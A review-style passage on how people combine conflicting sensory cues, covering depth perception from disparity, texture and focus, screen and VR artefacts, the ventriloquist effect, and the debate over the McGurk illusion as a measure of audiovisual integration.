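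For this pair of cues, the direction of the conflict can matter more than its size. If an experimenter tested brightness only in displays where it opposed disparity, they would conclude that brightness has no influence. The effect was modest for individuals, since only 6 of the 19 showed a significant increase even when the cues agreed. Hibbard and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with vertical bars in which brightness and disparity could signal opposite depths and cancel, so the surface looked flat. Averaging predicts this cancellation, so we can't conclude that people always ignore brightness when it disagrees with disparity.

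When one object partly hides another, this occlusion shows which is nearer but not by how much. Au, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting ordinal and metric depth information interferes with depth matching*, used a headset that adds computer images to a view of the real room. Twelve people saw a virtual letter A superimposed on a real panel 1.2 m away. Disparity placed the letter between 0.9 and 1.6 m away. The letter stayed in full view even when disparity placed it behind the panel, although an opaque panel would have hidden a real letter. After the letter disappeared, people moved a virtual disc to the distance at which they had seen it.

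People judged the letter's distance accurately when it was in front of the panel or when there was no panel. When disparity placed the letter behind the panel, they judged it too near, and the error grew with its distance behind the panel. In the researchers' model, a letter at 1.6 m behind an opaque panel should appear at about 1.4 m. Errors were smaller when the panel was highly transparent, so people seem to have considered how plausible it was to see a letter through it.

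The influence curve in this experiment kept rising over the whole 40 cm. The model offers a possible explanation. It treats occlusion as an expectation that falls off as a bell curve behind the panel, and disparity as another bell curve centred on the letter. If the two curves are equally wide, their product peaks halfway between panel and letter, so a letter 20 cm behind the panel appears 10 cm too near and one 40 cm behind appears 20 cm too near. Knill's shape cue has a long tail instead, because the figure might not be a circle, and that tail lets disparity take over when the conflict is large. Robustness therefore depends on whether the observer allows for an unusual explanation. Occlusion may lack a long tail here because few people have learned to expect letters to remain visible behind opaque panels.

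The virtual letter's contrast may be a simpler explanation for part of the error. High-contrast objects tend to look nearer, and Au and colleagues left the letter's brightness and contrast unchanged, whereas a real panel would dim a letter behind it.

A conflict in one property can also affect how people combine cues to another, as Gepshtein and colleagues found when they separated the seen and felt objects. In the 2022 study *Direction-selective modulation of visual motion rivalry by collocated tactile motion*, people viewed competing visual motions, and touch had no influence on what they saw when the tactile device was 15 cm away. A test with a small conflict in size may therefore be misleading unless the visual and tactile cues indicate the same location.

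### Neurons that prefer mismatched cues

Rideaux and Welchman propose how the brain could combine cues robustly without calculating the probability that both come from one source. Each unit in their model responds best to a particular pair of slants, one from texture and one from disparity. Many units are tuned to pairs that do not match, and these are called "what not" detectors because they signal what the surface is probably not. Units tuned to matching or nearly matching slants add support for a slant between the two that the cues indicate, while units tuned to strongly mismatched slants reduce that support.

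In this model, the change from adding to subtracting follows a cosine curve, which is almost flat near its peak, so a small conflict barely changes how the cues combine. A large conflict suppresses the compromise between the cues, and the more reliable cue determines the result. The same circuit handles both cases, so a large conflict can give a misleading measure of ordinary cue weights without engaging a separate mechanism.

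In their experiment, people compared the slants of surfaces. Precision improved when texture and disparity agreed. When the cues conflicted, people were less precise than with texture alone, but more precise than with disparity alone. This contradicts simple averaging, which predicts that a second cue improves precision whether or not it agrees with the first. The loss relative to texture was only just statistically significant, but the data favoured the new model over averaging by about 14 to 1.

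Rideaux and Welchman also used brain scans to measure GABA, the main chemical that neurons use to inhibit one another, in 18 people. People with more GABA around V3B/KO, a visual area involved in combining depth cues, were more precise with conflicting cues (r = 0.75) but not with agreeing cues (r = 0.10). A correlation in such a small group could have other causes, but passing a weak electric current through the same region impaired cue combination, which suggests that the region contributes to it.

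There is direct evidence of neurons with mismatched preferences in other primates. In area MSTd of the macaque, neurons respond both to the visual motion caused by the animal's own movement and to signals from the balance organs. Some prefer the same direction of travel in both senses, and others prefer opposite directions. Such neurons could be useful when, for example, the train next to yours pulls out and your eyes signal movement but your balance organs do not. Their existence makes the model plausible but does not show that such neurons suppress compromises between texture and disparity in people.

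Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, found evidence that the human brain estimates the positions of sounds and lights in several ways at once. While people located sounds and lights in a scanner, activity in auditory and visual areas represented the positions as if the signals had separate sources. Activity in the back part of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the upper part of the brain, represented the positions as if the signals shared one source. Activity matched an estimate that allowed for both possibilities only farther forward in the sulcus. This fits Körding and colleagues' model, in which an observer considers both possibilities on every trial and the size of the conflict changes only how much weight each one gets.

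### Conflicts inside the observer

So far, the size of a conflict has meant the difference an experimenter puts into the display. But the difference between the observer's estimates is what matters to the observer, and it may not be zero even when the display is consistent. Negen, Slater and colleagues (2022), in *Internal biases are linked to disrupted cue combination in children and adults*, call the average difference between two cues to the same thing an internal relative bias. If a loudspeaker and a light are both straight ahead but the sound seems to be 2 degrees to the right and the light 1 degree to the left, the bias is 3 degrees.

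Most studies have found that children under about ten are no more precise with two cues than with one. To test whether internal bias might be responsible, Negen and colleagues asked 95 children aged 7 to 10 which of two surfaces slanted more. On some trials one surface had only texture and the other only disparity, which showed how differently the child saw the same slant from the two cues. The median bias was 18.6 degrees, far larger than the conflicts experimenters usually introduce. Only children with a bias below the median were more precise with both cues than with their better one.

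The link was weak, however, with bias and age together explaining only about 8 percent of the variance in the benefit from a second cue. Each child did only 300 trials, so some of the largest biases, which exceeded 45 degrees, may reflect measurement error. A correlation also can't show that bias prevents children from combining cues.

A second experiment tested whether practice could reduce the bias. Thirty-nine adults had to locate a hidden cartoon dog using a sound, a cloud of moving dots or both. They then practised with one cue at a time and saw the correct position after each answer. Their average bias fell from 2.68 to 2.05 degrees, and having both cues helped them more than it had before practice, although they had received no feedback on trials with both.

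This could be an effect of practice instead of reduced bias. In a further planned test, Negen and colleagues found that bias did not predict how much each person benefited from a second cue, after controlling for the stage of the experiment and lasting differences between people (p = 0.41). In a later, unplanned analysis, they did find a strong relation before training. They estimated that people combined the cues on over 85 percent of trials where the bias was zero, but on fewer than 10 percent where it was twice the standard deviation of an ideal combined estimate. The group results support the idea, but the evidence for individuals is mixed.

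Internal bias complicates even careful experiments with small conflicts. Suppose texture and disparity both signal 30 degrees, but an observer sees 34 degrees from texture and 30 from disparity. If the experimenter keeps texture at 30 and raises disparity to 35, the observer's internal conflict shrinks from 4 degrees to 1. If the experimenter lowers disparity to 25 instead, it grows to 9. The two displays have equal conflicts on the screen, but one might fall on the straight part of the observer's influence curve and the other on the part where it bends. Testing both directions, as Ernst and Banks did, can expose such a difference if the experimenter analyses them separately instead of averaging them, which would hide it.

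## Unintended conflicts in laboratory displays

The screen, like an observer's internal biases, can put cues in conflict even when the display is meant to be consistent. Suppose an experimenter draws a ridge whose texture and disparity both signal a depth of 30 mm. The light still comes from a flat surface, which the eye can detect through blur in the retinal image and through accommodation, the change in the power of the eye's lens as it focuses. *3D Displays* (Banks, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) calls these focus cues. If you focus on the crest of a real ridge, its base looks slightly blurred. On a screen, the crest and base are equally sharp, so the focus cues signal a depth of zero, 30 mm less than texture and disparity signal.

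Most experiments on depth use computer screens, and Landy and colleagues say that researchers very often ignore the unintended depth cues from the screen itself. They worry that some theories of depth perception explain effects of the screen rather than how people ordinarily see depth.

### Real ridges and ridges on a screen

Buckley and Frisby (1993) compared ridges on a screen with real ones. On the screen, they varied the depth signalled by disparity and by texture independently, and both cues clearly affected how much depth observers reported. They made the real ridges by bending textured cards over wooden forms. The shape of the form determined the disparity, and they distorted the pattern on the card before bending it to make texture signal a different depth. With these ridges, perceived depth depended almost entirely on disparity.

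Landy and colleagues explain the difference by adding focus (F) to the weighted average of disparity (D) and texture (T):

perceived depth = w<sub>D</sub>d<sub>D</sub> + w<sub>T</sub>d<sub>T</sub> + w<sub>F</sub>d<sub>F</sub>, where the three weights add up to 1

On a real ridge, disparity and focus both follow the shape of the wood, so d<sub>F</sub> equals d<sub>D</sub>:

perceived depth = (w<sub>D</sub> + w<sub>F</sub>)d<sub>D</sub> + w<sub>T</sub>d<sub>T</sub>

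If texture stays constant, a graph of perceived depth against disparity depth has a slope of w<sub>D</sub> + w<sub>F</sub>. The measured slope was about 0.95, which leaves only 0.05 for texture. On a screen, d<sub>F</sub> is always zero, so the focus term disappears:

perceived depth = w<sub>D</sub>d<sub>D</sub> + w<sub>T</sub>d<sub>T</sub>

The slope is now the disparity weight alone. It was always lower than the slope for real ridges, as expected if focus cues have any weight. The table shows what would happen with weights of 0.70 for disparity, 0.05 for texture and 0.25 for focus.

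| Depth from disparity | Depth from texture | Perceived depth, real ridge | Perceived depth, screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 40 mm | 21.0 mm | 16.0 mm |
| 30 mm | 40 mm | 30.5 mm | 23.0 mm |
| 30 mm | 30 mm | 30.0 mm | 22.5 mm |

In the last row the experimenter has not introduced any conflict, but the ridge on the screen loses a quarter of its depth.

Fixed weights cannot explain all the results, however. On the screen, texture dominated when it signalled a shallow ridge, and disparity dominated when texture signalled a deep one. With fixed weights, texture would have mattered as little on the screen as it did on the real ridges. Texture is more reliable on steep surfaces, but that would predict the opposite pattern. A robust rule might explain the results, because texture that signals a shallow ridge roughly agrees with the focus cues, and the rule would then discount disparity as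 the outlier.

### The pinhole experiment

Frisby, Buckley and Horsman (1995) repeated the comparison with observers looking through pinholes, which make near and far points about equally sharp and let the eye settle at a fixed focus. The focus cues from a real ridge therefore signal a flat surface, as they already do on a screen. The results for real ridges became similar to those for the screen, while those for the screen did not change.

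This is strong evidence that focus cues caused much of the original difference. The observers were still looking at card and wood, so poor computer graphics cannot explain why their results now resembled those for the screen. Pinholes also dim the image and narrow the view, but these effects should have changed the screen results too.

The experiment also shows that pinholes do not remove focus cues. If they did, disparity and texture would share all the weight. With the weights in the example, the slope would be 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93, for both kinds of ridge. The slope would hardly change for real ridges but would rise from 0.70 for ridges on the screen. Frisby and his colleagues found the reverse, so the focus cues still signalled zero depth.

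Confusing a missing cue with a cue that signals zero can also distort measurements of precision, because of the error that Scarfe identified in experiments that hold one cue constant. Bradshaw and Rogers (1996) measured the threshold for each of two depth cues while the other signalled a flat surface. If each cue alone had a standard deviation of 2 mm, and we define the threshold as that standard deviation, the threshold measured against a flat second cue would be 2.83 mm. An experimenter who mistook this for the noise of a single cue would predict a threshold of 2 mm with both cues. The actual threshold with both, 1.41 mm, would then look like an extra benefit from an interaction between them. Bradshaw and Rogers did conclude that their cues interacted, but Landy and colleagues found that simple averaging predicted the data reasonably well.

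### Which measurements does flatness distort?

Perturbation analysis is fairly well protected against the screen's flatness cues because observers usually compare two surfaces on the same screen. Suppose texture and motion each have a weight of 0.4, and flatness cues, which indicate zero depth, have a weight of 0.2. A surface with a texture depth of 10 cm and a motion depth of 12 cm will look 8.8 cm deep. So will a surface whose texture and motion both indicate 11 cm, and the two will match. The experimenter will correctly conclude that texture and motion have equal influence, but will not discover that both surfaces look too flat.

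The flattening becomes visible if the two surfaces differ in reliability. Suppose the experimenter adds noise to the first surface only. This lowers the weights of texture and motion to 0.3 each and raises the weight of flatness to 0.4. The surface now looks 6.6 cm deep and matches a consistent surface 8.25 cm deep, which is shallower than either texture or motion indicates. Young, Landy and Maloney found this kind of effect in 1993. The weights they measured for texture and motion summed to less than one.

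The slant experiments by Hillis and colleagues and by Knill and Saunders are somewhat more vulnerable to the display's flatness cues, because the reliability of texture changes with slant. These cues can therefore affect surfaces of different slants by different amounts.

Flatness is a greater problem for claims about how deep a surface looks, including the vector-sum account of why two cues give more depth than one. In an experiment by Heinrich Bülthoff, observers viewed a display with one eye and matched its depth to that of a stereo display. The matched depth was too small when the display had only texture or only shading, but about right when it had both. Bülthoff and Yuille took this as evidence of strong fusion. Landy and colleagues reply that each added cue reduces the influence of flatness. The stereo display may also have looked too flat, in which case a correct match would not show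 that either display looked as deep as it should.

### Focus and the perception of distance

Watt, Akeley and colleagues (2005), in *Focus cues affect perceived depth*, tested focus cues by tilting the screen so that its slant could differ from the slant simulated in the picture. When people used one eye and had only perspective and texture to judge by, tilting the screen changed the slant they reported, consistent with a reliability-weighted average. It made no difference when they used both eyes and had disparity.

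The result with both eyes is hard to reconcile with Landy and colleagues' analysis of the ridges, which gives focus its own weight even when disparity is present. Perhaps blur is more informative about a ridge than about a slanted plane. A focus weight measured with one display may not apply to another.

In their second experiment, Watt and colleagues found an indirect effect of focus that does occur when people view with both eyes. They varied a surface's simulated distance and focal distance separately, and perceived slant changed with focal distance. The visual system needs an estimate of distance to convert disparity into depth, and focus contributes to that estimate.

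Suppose the screen is 40 cm away and focus has 25 percent of the influence on perceived distance. An object simulated at 80 cm will seem to be 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 cm away. Because the depth for a given disparity grows with the square of the distance, it will seem to have only (70/80)², or 77 percent, of its simulated depth. An object simulated at 30 cm will seem to be 32.5 cm away and will look 17 percent too deep.

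These errors resemble a well-known failure of depth constancy, the ability to see the same depth in an object at different distances. Ranson (2025) writes that far objects look too small and flat, and near objects look too big and stretched in depth. The screen may cause some of this failure. Watt and colleagues found significantly better constancy when focal distance changed along with simulated distance than when it stayed fixed. Landy and colleagues conclude from this work that people allow for distance almost perfectly once all cues to flatness are gone.

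*Stereoscopic depth constancy* (Guan and Banks, 2016) supports this conclusion. Guan and Banks gave observers accurate focus, vergence and vertical disparity cues to distance. Vergence is the angle at which the eyes turn inward to look at the same point, and vertical disparity is the small difference in height between the two eyes' images of a point. Suppose an observer has to match a ridge 2 cm deep at a distance of 50 cm with another ridge at 100 cm. An observer with perfect constancy will choose a ridge 2 cm deep, while one who matches the disparities instead will choose a ridge about 8 cm deep, because doubling the distance divides the disparity by four. Guan and Banks found nearly complete constancy. Because all three cues were accurate, their result does not isolate the contribution of focus, but Watt and colleagues' second experiment does.

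Linton (2024) disagrees with this account of constancy and presents a stereo illusion as evidence that perceived depth follows the disparities at the eyes, not the three-dimensional layout of the scene. He also discusses the alternative explanation that the illusion is another failure of constancy. Guan and Banks's result is hard to reconcile with his view, because their observers did not simply match disparities.

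Incorrect focus cues also make stereo displays harder to use. In *Vergence-accommodation conflicts hinder visual performance and cause visual fatigue*, Hoffman, Girshick and colleagues (2008) built a display with correct or nearly correct focus cues, and people using it identified stereo patterns faster, detected finer differences in disparity and saw less distorted depth. Stereo displays cause fatigue because the eyes have to turn towards the simulated object while focusing on the screen. *The Statistics of Eye Movements and Binocular Disparities during VR Gaming* explains that these two responses are linked, so turning the eyes inward also makes them focus nearer. The link makes both responses faster and more accurate in ordinary viewing, but the visual system has to work against it on a stereo display.

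### Does virtual reality solve the problem?

A virtual-reality headset lets people walk around a scene, which meets part of Gibson's objection to pictures. It also allows conflicts that would be impossible in a real room. Scarfe and Glennerster (2021), in *Combining cues to judge distance and direction in an immersive virtual reality environment*, had people look at a red ball 1.6 m away in a room with brick walls and a tiled floor. The display went blank for half a second, and the room then reappeared at anywhere from half to twice its original size. The whole room, including the bricks and tiles, was scaled around a point between the observer's eyes, so it looked the same as before from that point. None of the observers reported noticing that the room had changed size.

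In the distance task, five people judged whether a second ball was nearer or farther than the first. Suppose the first ball was 1.6 m away and the room then doubled in size. A ball at the same place relative to the tiles and walls would now be 3.2 m away. Vergence and the shifts in the image as the head moves can still indicate the physical distance, because the separation of the eyes and the movements of the body have not changed. Someone who gives the room 60 percent of the weight and these other cues 40 percent should judge a ball at 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 3.2 = 2.56 m to be as far away as the first.

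Scarfe and Glennerster predicted each person's weights from separate measurements of sensitivity to the two kinds of cue. The predictions explained 95 percent of the variance in the measured weights when people stood near a wall, and 78 percent when they stood near the middle of the room. So the standard rule predicted distance judgements well even though the conflict was large. But they do not treat this as good evidence that people combined the cues optimally, because predictions can explain much of the variance and still be wrong, and because a rule should be compared with alternative rules.

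The same people's judgements of distance and direction were also inconsistent with each other. In the direction task, people looked at the ball, walked 1.8 m to the right and judged whether a second ball lay to the left or right of where the first had been. Near the middle of the room, their judgements were off by an average of 5.6 degrees, the error expected if they thought they had walked about 2.2 m. Their distance judgements had little bias. In eight of ten comparisons, the best model used different cue weights and different biases for the two tasks. A weight measured for distance therefore may not apply to direction, even for the same person in the same room.

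Scarfe and Glennerster did not vary the focus cues. If the headset's focal distance stayed fixed, the focus cues would have indicated the same distance for both balls. Their effect should largely cancel out when people compare the balls, as with two surfaces on one screen, but they could still affect how far away each ball looks.

According to *Impact of focus cue presentation on perceived realism of 3-D scene structure* (2024), most commercial headsets still show everything at one focal distance. Researchers measure the resulting conflict between the distance at which the eyes focus and the distance at which they converge in dioptres, the inverse of the distance in metres. If a headset's focal distance is 2 m and a virtual object is 50 cm away, the eyes should focus at 0.5 dioptres but converge at 2 dioptres, a conflict of 1.5 dioptres.

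The effect of this conflict on judgements of distance is less clear. Pladere, Luguzis and colleagues (2021), in *When virtual and real worlds coexist*, cite some experiments in which people judged distance accurately, or nearly so, with conflicts from about 0.5 to 4 dioptres, and others in which people overestimated or underestimated it. Pladere and colleagues used a single augmented-reality headset to compare showing images at several focal distances with showing them at only one. Forty people moved a real pointer to match the distance of a virtual image. They were faster when the focal distance matched the image. Correct focus improved accuracy more for people with mild problems in focusing or aligning their eyes than for people with normal vision. Such problems often cause no symptoms and go undetected by the usual tests of sharpness and stereo vision, so researchers may include people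 who have them without knowing it.

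## Conflicts between sound and sight, and the McGurk effect

Unintended conflicts also occur away from screens. De Gelder and Bertelson point out that the senses disagree in everyday life, so an artificial conflict can simulate a natural one. Some natural conflicts are brief, because noise usually disturbs one sense at a time. Others last much longer. As a child grows, for example, the ears move farther apart, which changes the cues to where a sound comes from.

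One of these cues is the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other. Suppose a child's ears are 12 cm apart and a sound comes from 30 degrees to the left. Ignoring the detour around the head, the sound travels 12 × sin 30° = 6 cm farther to reach the right ear. When the child has grown and the ears are 15 cm apart, it travels 7.5 cm farther. A child who still interpreted the delay as if the ears were 12 cm apart would hear the sound at about 39 degrees, because 12 × sin 39° ≈ 7.5. If the child can also see the source, vision can help correct the error.

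When people in laboratory experiments point to bursts of sound while trying to ignore flashes a short distance away, they usually err in the direction of the flashes. This is the ventriloquist effect, named after performers who speak without moving their lips while moving a puppet in time with the words. The sound usually seems to shift only part of the way to the flash, so vision does not simply replace hearing. After many such trials, people also misplace sounds that come without a flash, in the direction of the earlier flashes. This aftereffect suggests that the brain has recalibrated hearing, as it must when the head grows.

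### Perception or strategy?

De Gelder and Bertelson argue that laboratory results generalise to everyday life only if they reflect automatic perception rather than a strategy for the task. A person who hears a sound in one place and sees a flash in another may wonder why the flash is there and treat it as a hint. Telling people to ignore the flash does not solve the problem, because anyone who notices the discrepancy can still decide how to respond to it.

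Bertelson and Aschersleben dealt with this by using a staircase, a procedure in which each answer determines the next stimulus. Listeners heard three tone bursts and said whether they came from the left or right of centre. The experiment randomly mixed two series of trials, one beginning with sounds far to the left and the other with sounds far to the right. After each "left" answer, the next sound in that series moved one step to the right, and after each "right" answer, one step to the left. Both series therefore approached the centre until the listener's answers began to reverse, a sign that the listener could no longer tell which side the sound was on.

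When a light flashed in the centre in time with the tones, the reversals began with the sounds farther out. Suppose they began three steps out without the flash and eight steps out with it. With the flash, a listener could not tell which side of it a sound eight steps to the left was on, and so could not deliberately shift the answer towards it. The flash must have changed where the sound seemed to be. The effect disappeared when the flashes and tones were out of time.

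Driver found the same pull without asking people where sounds came from. He played two streams of words from one loudspeaker and asked people to repeat one of them, while a video showed the face of the person speaking those words. People did better when the screen was away from the loudspeaker than when it was close. Presumably, seeing the face made its words seem to come from a different place than the competing words, which made them easier to follow.

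People who do not notice a flash cannot use it as a hint. De Gelder and Bertelson describe a test of five patients with unilateral neglect, a condition in which brain damage prevents people from attending to one side of what they see, usually the left. The patients pointed to a tone in the centre while a bright square appeared on the left, on the right or on both sides. They almost never reported the left square, but their pointing shifted slightly and consistently towards it. The right square, which they did notice, had erratic effects, probably because the patients adopted different strategies. Strategies can therefore distort the results of such experiments, but they do not explain the whole effect.

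Only some influences between the senses are independent of awareness. In two people with damage to the visual cortex, a facial expression in the blind part of the visual field affected how they processed the emotion in a voice. A frightening picture, such as one of a snake, did so only where they could see it.

These tests can show that an influence is automatic, but an automatic process might still work differently when the senses conflict. The dispute over the McGurk effect is mainly about whether it does.

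### How the McGurk effect became a standard measure

In 1976 Harry McGurk and John MacDonald dubbed a voice saying "ba-ba" onto a film of a face saying "ga-ga". According to *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes*, a 2021 review, about 98 percent of adults and 80 percent of preschool children reported hearing "da-da". Speakers close their lips to say "ba" but not to say "ga" or "da", so "da" fits what the viewer sees.

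The illusion persists when people know about the mismatch, and even when the voice and face belong to people of different sexes. It is also easier to test than how well people understand speech in noise, so researchers began to use the share of trials on which a person hears "da" as a measure of how well that person integrates sound and sight. They have used this measure to study development, ageing and schizophrenia. The original paper had about 7,500 citations by 2021, according to *The McGurk illusion* (Van Engen, 2021).

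Massaro (2017), in *The McGurk Effect*, compares this history to Piltdown Man's, a fake fossil that misled scientists for about four decades because they concentrated on it instead of looking for other evidence. He objects that researchers have seldom looked far beyond the original stimulus, not that the illusion is fake.

Individuals also differ far more than the figure of 98 percent suggests. Brown, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *What accounts for individual differences in susceptibility to the McGurk effect?*, note that rates in some studies range from 0 to 100 percent. They found that susceptibility varied with how well people could tell from a face where in the mouth the speaker was forming a consonant. Some of the variation therefore comes from reading the face rather than combining it with the voice, which makes the range less useful as a measure of integration.

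With so much variation, small groups can easily differ by chance. Earlier studies reported a weaker effect in native Mandarin speakers than in English speakers, but Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues found similar effects in the two groups (*The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English*, 2025).

### Does the illusion predict how much a face helps?

Seeing a talker helps people understand speech in noise. If the McGurk rate measures integration, people with high rates should benefit more from seeing the talker. Iqbal, Shahin and colleagues (2023), in *The McGurk Illusion*, cite an experiment in which Kristin Van Engen's group found no such advantage.

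That experiment tested 39 young adults, who heard sentences in noise with and without a video of the speaker. The researchers divided each person's improvement with the video by the largest improvement possible. Someone who recognises 40 percent of the words from sound alone and 70 percent with the video has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, a score of 0.5. The rank correlations between this score and the McGurk rate ranged from −0.21 to 0.06, and none was significant. But each condition included only four sentences, with 16 scored words between them, so the scores were imprecise and the experiment could have missed a modest relation.

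Other results are similarly inconclusive. In a later experiment with 33 people, the McGurk rate and the benefit from seeing the talker had a nonsignificant correlation of 0.26. *Treatment of Age-Related Hearing Loss Alters Audiovisual Integration and Resting-State Functional Connectivity*, a 2021 hearing-aid trial, found a tendency for people who had more illusions to understand audiovisual speech better (r = −0.457, where lower scores mean better understanding, p = 0.075). Six months later the correlation was not significant. There may be a weak relation, but a correlation of 0.26 would account for only about 7 percent of the differences between people, which is too little to use a person's McGurk rate as a measure of how much they benefit from seeing a talker.

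Van Engen, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Audiovisual speech perception*, argue that the field should move beyond the McGurk illusion. According to Iqbal and colleagues, the paper's reasons are that the illusion rarely occurs in everyday life and that, unlike real conversation, it depends on isolated syllables.

### Does the brain process the illusion differently?

Erickson, Zielinski and colleagues (2014), in *Distinct cortical locations for integration of audiovisual speech and the McGurk effect*, scanned ten people as they heard syllables, saw them spoken silently, or did both at once, with sound and sight either matching or forming a McGurk pair. The researchers looked for places in the brain that responded more to sound and sight together than to either alone. For matching speech, they found one in the left posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the temporal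 lobe. For McGurk speech, they found two clusters farther forward, on the neighbouring ridge, the superior temporal gyrus. Nine of the ten people showed this stronger response to matching speech in or near the groove, and nine showed it to McGurk speech on or near the ridge.

Erickson and colleagues suggest that the groove compares and integrates the signals, while the ridge produces the new syllable. The evidence for this division is limited. They compared each kind of audiovisual speech with sound or sight alone, but not directly with the other kind. All the matching speech came in the first run and all the McGurk speech in the second, so practice or fatigue might have contributed to the results. They also did not include mismatched syllables that fail to produce an illusion, so they could not separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of hearing a new syllable. In earlier work,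 magnetic stimulation of the groove made the illusion less common, so the groove seems to contribute to both kinds of speech.

Morís Fernández, Torralba and Soto-Faraco (2018), in *Theta oscillations reflect conflict processing in the perception of the McGurk illusion*, emphasise a more obvious difference, that natural speech contains no conflict. They studied theta oscillations, rhythms of about four to eight cycles a second in the brain's electrical activity. Theta activity differed between matching and McGurk speech, and the pattern of the difference across the scalp resembled the one in a Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The resemblance suggests that a general system for handling conflict responds to both McGurk speech and the Stroop task.

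An earlier brain-scanning study by Morís Fernández's group supports this view. *Attentional modulation of multisensory integration across the cortical hierarchy* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that, in that study, the anterior cingulate cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus responded more when people experienced the illusion than when the same clip did not produce it. Researchers associate the anterior cingulate cortex in particular with monitoring conflict.

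But *How prior expectations shape multisensory perception* reports more activity in the left inferior frontal sulcus, next to that gyrus, when people did not experience the illusion and correctly reported the sound. People were also more likely to experience the illusion when the surrounding trials contained matching speech. Perhaps these regions respond to how hard it is to decide whether the signals belong together, which would depend on the clip, the person and the context.

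Lindborg, Baart and colleagues (2019) tested whether theta activity indicates conflict in *Speech-specific audiovisual integration modulates induced theta-band oscillations*. They reanalysed recordings from people who heard sine-wave speech, which replaces a voice with a few pure tones. It sounds like whistles or computer beeps until someone explains that it is speech, and only people who hear it as speech experience the McGurk illusion with it. The researchers could therefore compare responses to the same stimuli with and without integration.

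In recordings from 28 people, those who heard the tones as speech had less theta activity while watching matching lip movements (p = 0.02). These stimuli contained no conflict, so the difference probably reflects integration. In a second set of recordings, Lindborg and colleagues found no difference in theta activity between matching and McGurk speech. This finding is weaker evidence, because each group had only 15 people and the recordings did not show the integration effect either.

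A later reply, *Perceptual uncertainty explains activation differences between audiovisual congruent speech and McGurk stimuli* (2024), contrasts the critics' view that the illusion arises from a different kind of process with Bayesian theories that explain congruent and McGurk speech in the same way. Kim and Lee attribute the extra frontal activity during the illusion to uncertainty about the syllable. If they are right, similar activity should appear when a listener struggles to follow matching speech in a noisy café. They think the prefrontal cortex both detects mismatches and resolves the uncertainty they cause, so they do not treat the two explanations as mutually exclusive.

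### Is the illusion a failure to integrate?

Iqbal and colleagues propose that people hear "da" because the brain fails to integrate sight and sound. In their account, seeing the mouth move suppresses the brain's response to the sound, and the consonant people see then normally influences the one they hear. But the lips give little sign of the consonant in "ga", so people instead hear a common consonant such as "d", "t" or "th".

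To test this, they gave 34 people two tasks. In one, participants reported what they heard while watching McGurk clips. In the other, they listened to words and made-up words in which silence replaced a consonant, and typed exactly what they heard. Those who more often filled the silence incorrectly with "d", "t" or "th" also experienced the McGurk illusion more often (r = 0.397, p = 0.020), a correlation that accounts for about 16 percent of the variation. Sixteen of the 34 people never experienced the illusion, so the result depends heavily on the other 18. The correlation could also arise if some people are generally more ready than others to report "d" when unsure.

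The same laboratory had earlier proposed that the fallback happens in vision. In *Rethinking the Mechanisms Underlying the McGurk Illusion*, Gonzales, Backer and colleagues (2021) found that people often saw "da" or "ta" in silent videos of syllables such as "ga". A second experiment with a different talker did not replicate this. Such lip movements are also not always hard to read. In *Metacognition in the audiovisual McGurk illusion*, a 2023 study, people using sight alone identified where a speaker formed "g" or "k" about as accurately as they identified "b" or "p" from sound alone.

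The word "failure" can also be misleading, because if seeing the mouth suppresses the sound, vision has already influenced hearing, even if the listener doesn't hear the consonant shown on the lips. Iqbal and colleagues offer a theory of which step fails, but they don't show that the senses remain separate.

### The defence of the effect as a research tool

Iqbal and colleagues do not think the illusion is a good measure of integration, but they defend the use of stimuli that rarely or never occur in everyday life. They call this "reverse engineering" because an unusual input can reveal how a system built by ordinary experience works. They add that video calls have made mismatched speech more common than it was in 1976.

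Other defenders think the illusion does reveal how people process ordinary speech, as long as researchers compare recordings instead of people. They recorded one woman saying "ba" twenty times and dubbed each recording onto the same video of her saying "ga". Although only the sound differed, the illusion rate ranged from 25 to 65 percent. They then played two of the recordings in noise, without the video. At one noise level, listeners recognised the "ba" that rarely caused the illusion 98 percent of the time, but recognised the one that often caused it only 53 percent of the time. The illusion was therefore more common with the less distinct "ba".

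Yet across 38 people, the illusion rate had almost no correlation with the ability to recognise the syllable in noise (r = −0.09). The defenders explain this with a version of the causal-inference model, in which a listener first judges whether the voice and face belong together. Listeners have little doubt about this when the speech matches, so they differ mainly in how clearly they hear and see. Their responses to a McGurk clip also depend on how much mismatch they will tolerate.

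As a simplified example, suppose one listener treats the voice and face as a single source on 90 percent of trials and hears "da" on half of those. A second listener treats them as a single source on 50 percent of trials and hears "da" on 90 percent of those. Both have an illusion rate of 45 percent, but they combine the signals differently. When the voice and face match, neither listener would have much reason to treat them as separate sources, and the face might influence the second listener more.

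The same problem can affect any display with a noticeable conflict, not only speech. An experimenter who compares two groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers, may mistake a difference in tolerance of the conflict for a difference in how they combine the senses. Also measuring how much each person benefits from matching signals would help to distinguish the two.

### What is peculiar to speech

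Conflict processing also occurs outside speech. *The role of conflict processing in multisensory perception* describes a brain-scanning experiment in which the anterior cingulate cortex was more active when a sound and a light came from different places than when they came from the same place. In *Conflict in Multisensory Perception*, Soto-Faraco (2021) finds it remarkable that researchers rely heavily on conflict to study the senses yet have neglected theories of how the brain detects and resolves it. He proposes adding conflict detection and resolution to the causal-inference framework.

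Unlike slant, speech sounds are heard as distinct categories. In a slant experiment, the match shows how far each cue moved the percept, but a report of "da" does not. Different pairs of syllables also produce different kinds of result. De Gelder and Bertelson distinguish fusions such as "da", which is neither the syllable heard nor the one seen, from blends, in which both remain. For example, a face saying "ba" with a voice saying "da" can produce "abda". They suggest that a percept with a new identity may need a different explanation from one that averages two estimates of the same quantity.

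Experimenters also cannot easily make the conflict small enough to escape notice, because "ba" and "ga" are different syllables. They can shift a sound's location or a surface's slant by just a few degrees. Soto-Faraco and Alsius (2006), in *Conscious access to the unisensory components of a cross-modal illusion*, question whether people who experience the illusion have only a unified percept. If people can still access the separate sound and sight, the mismatch may affect their answers even when they report "da".

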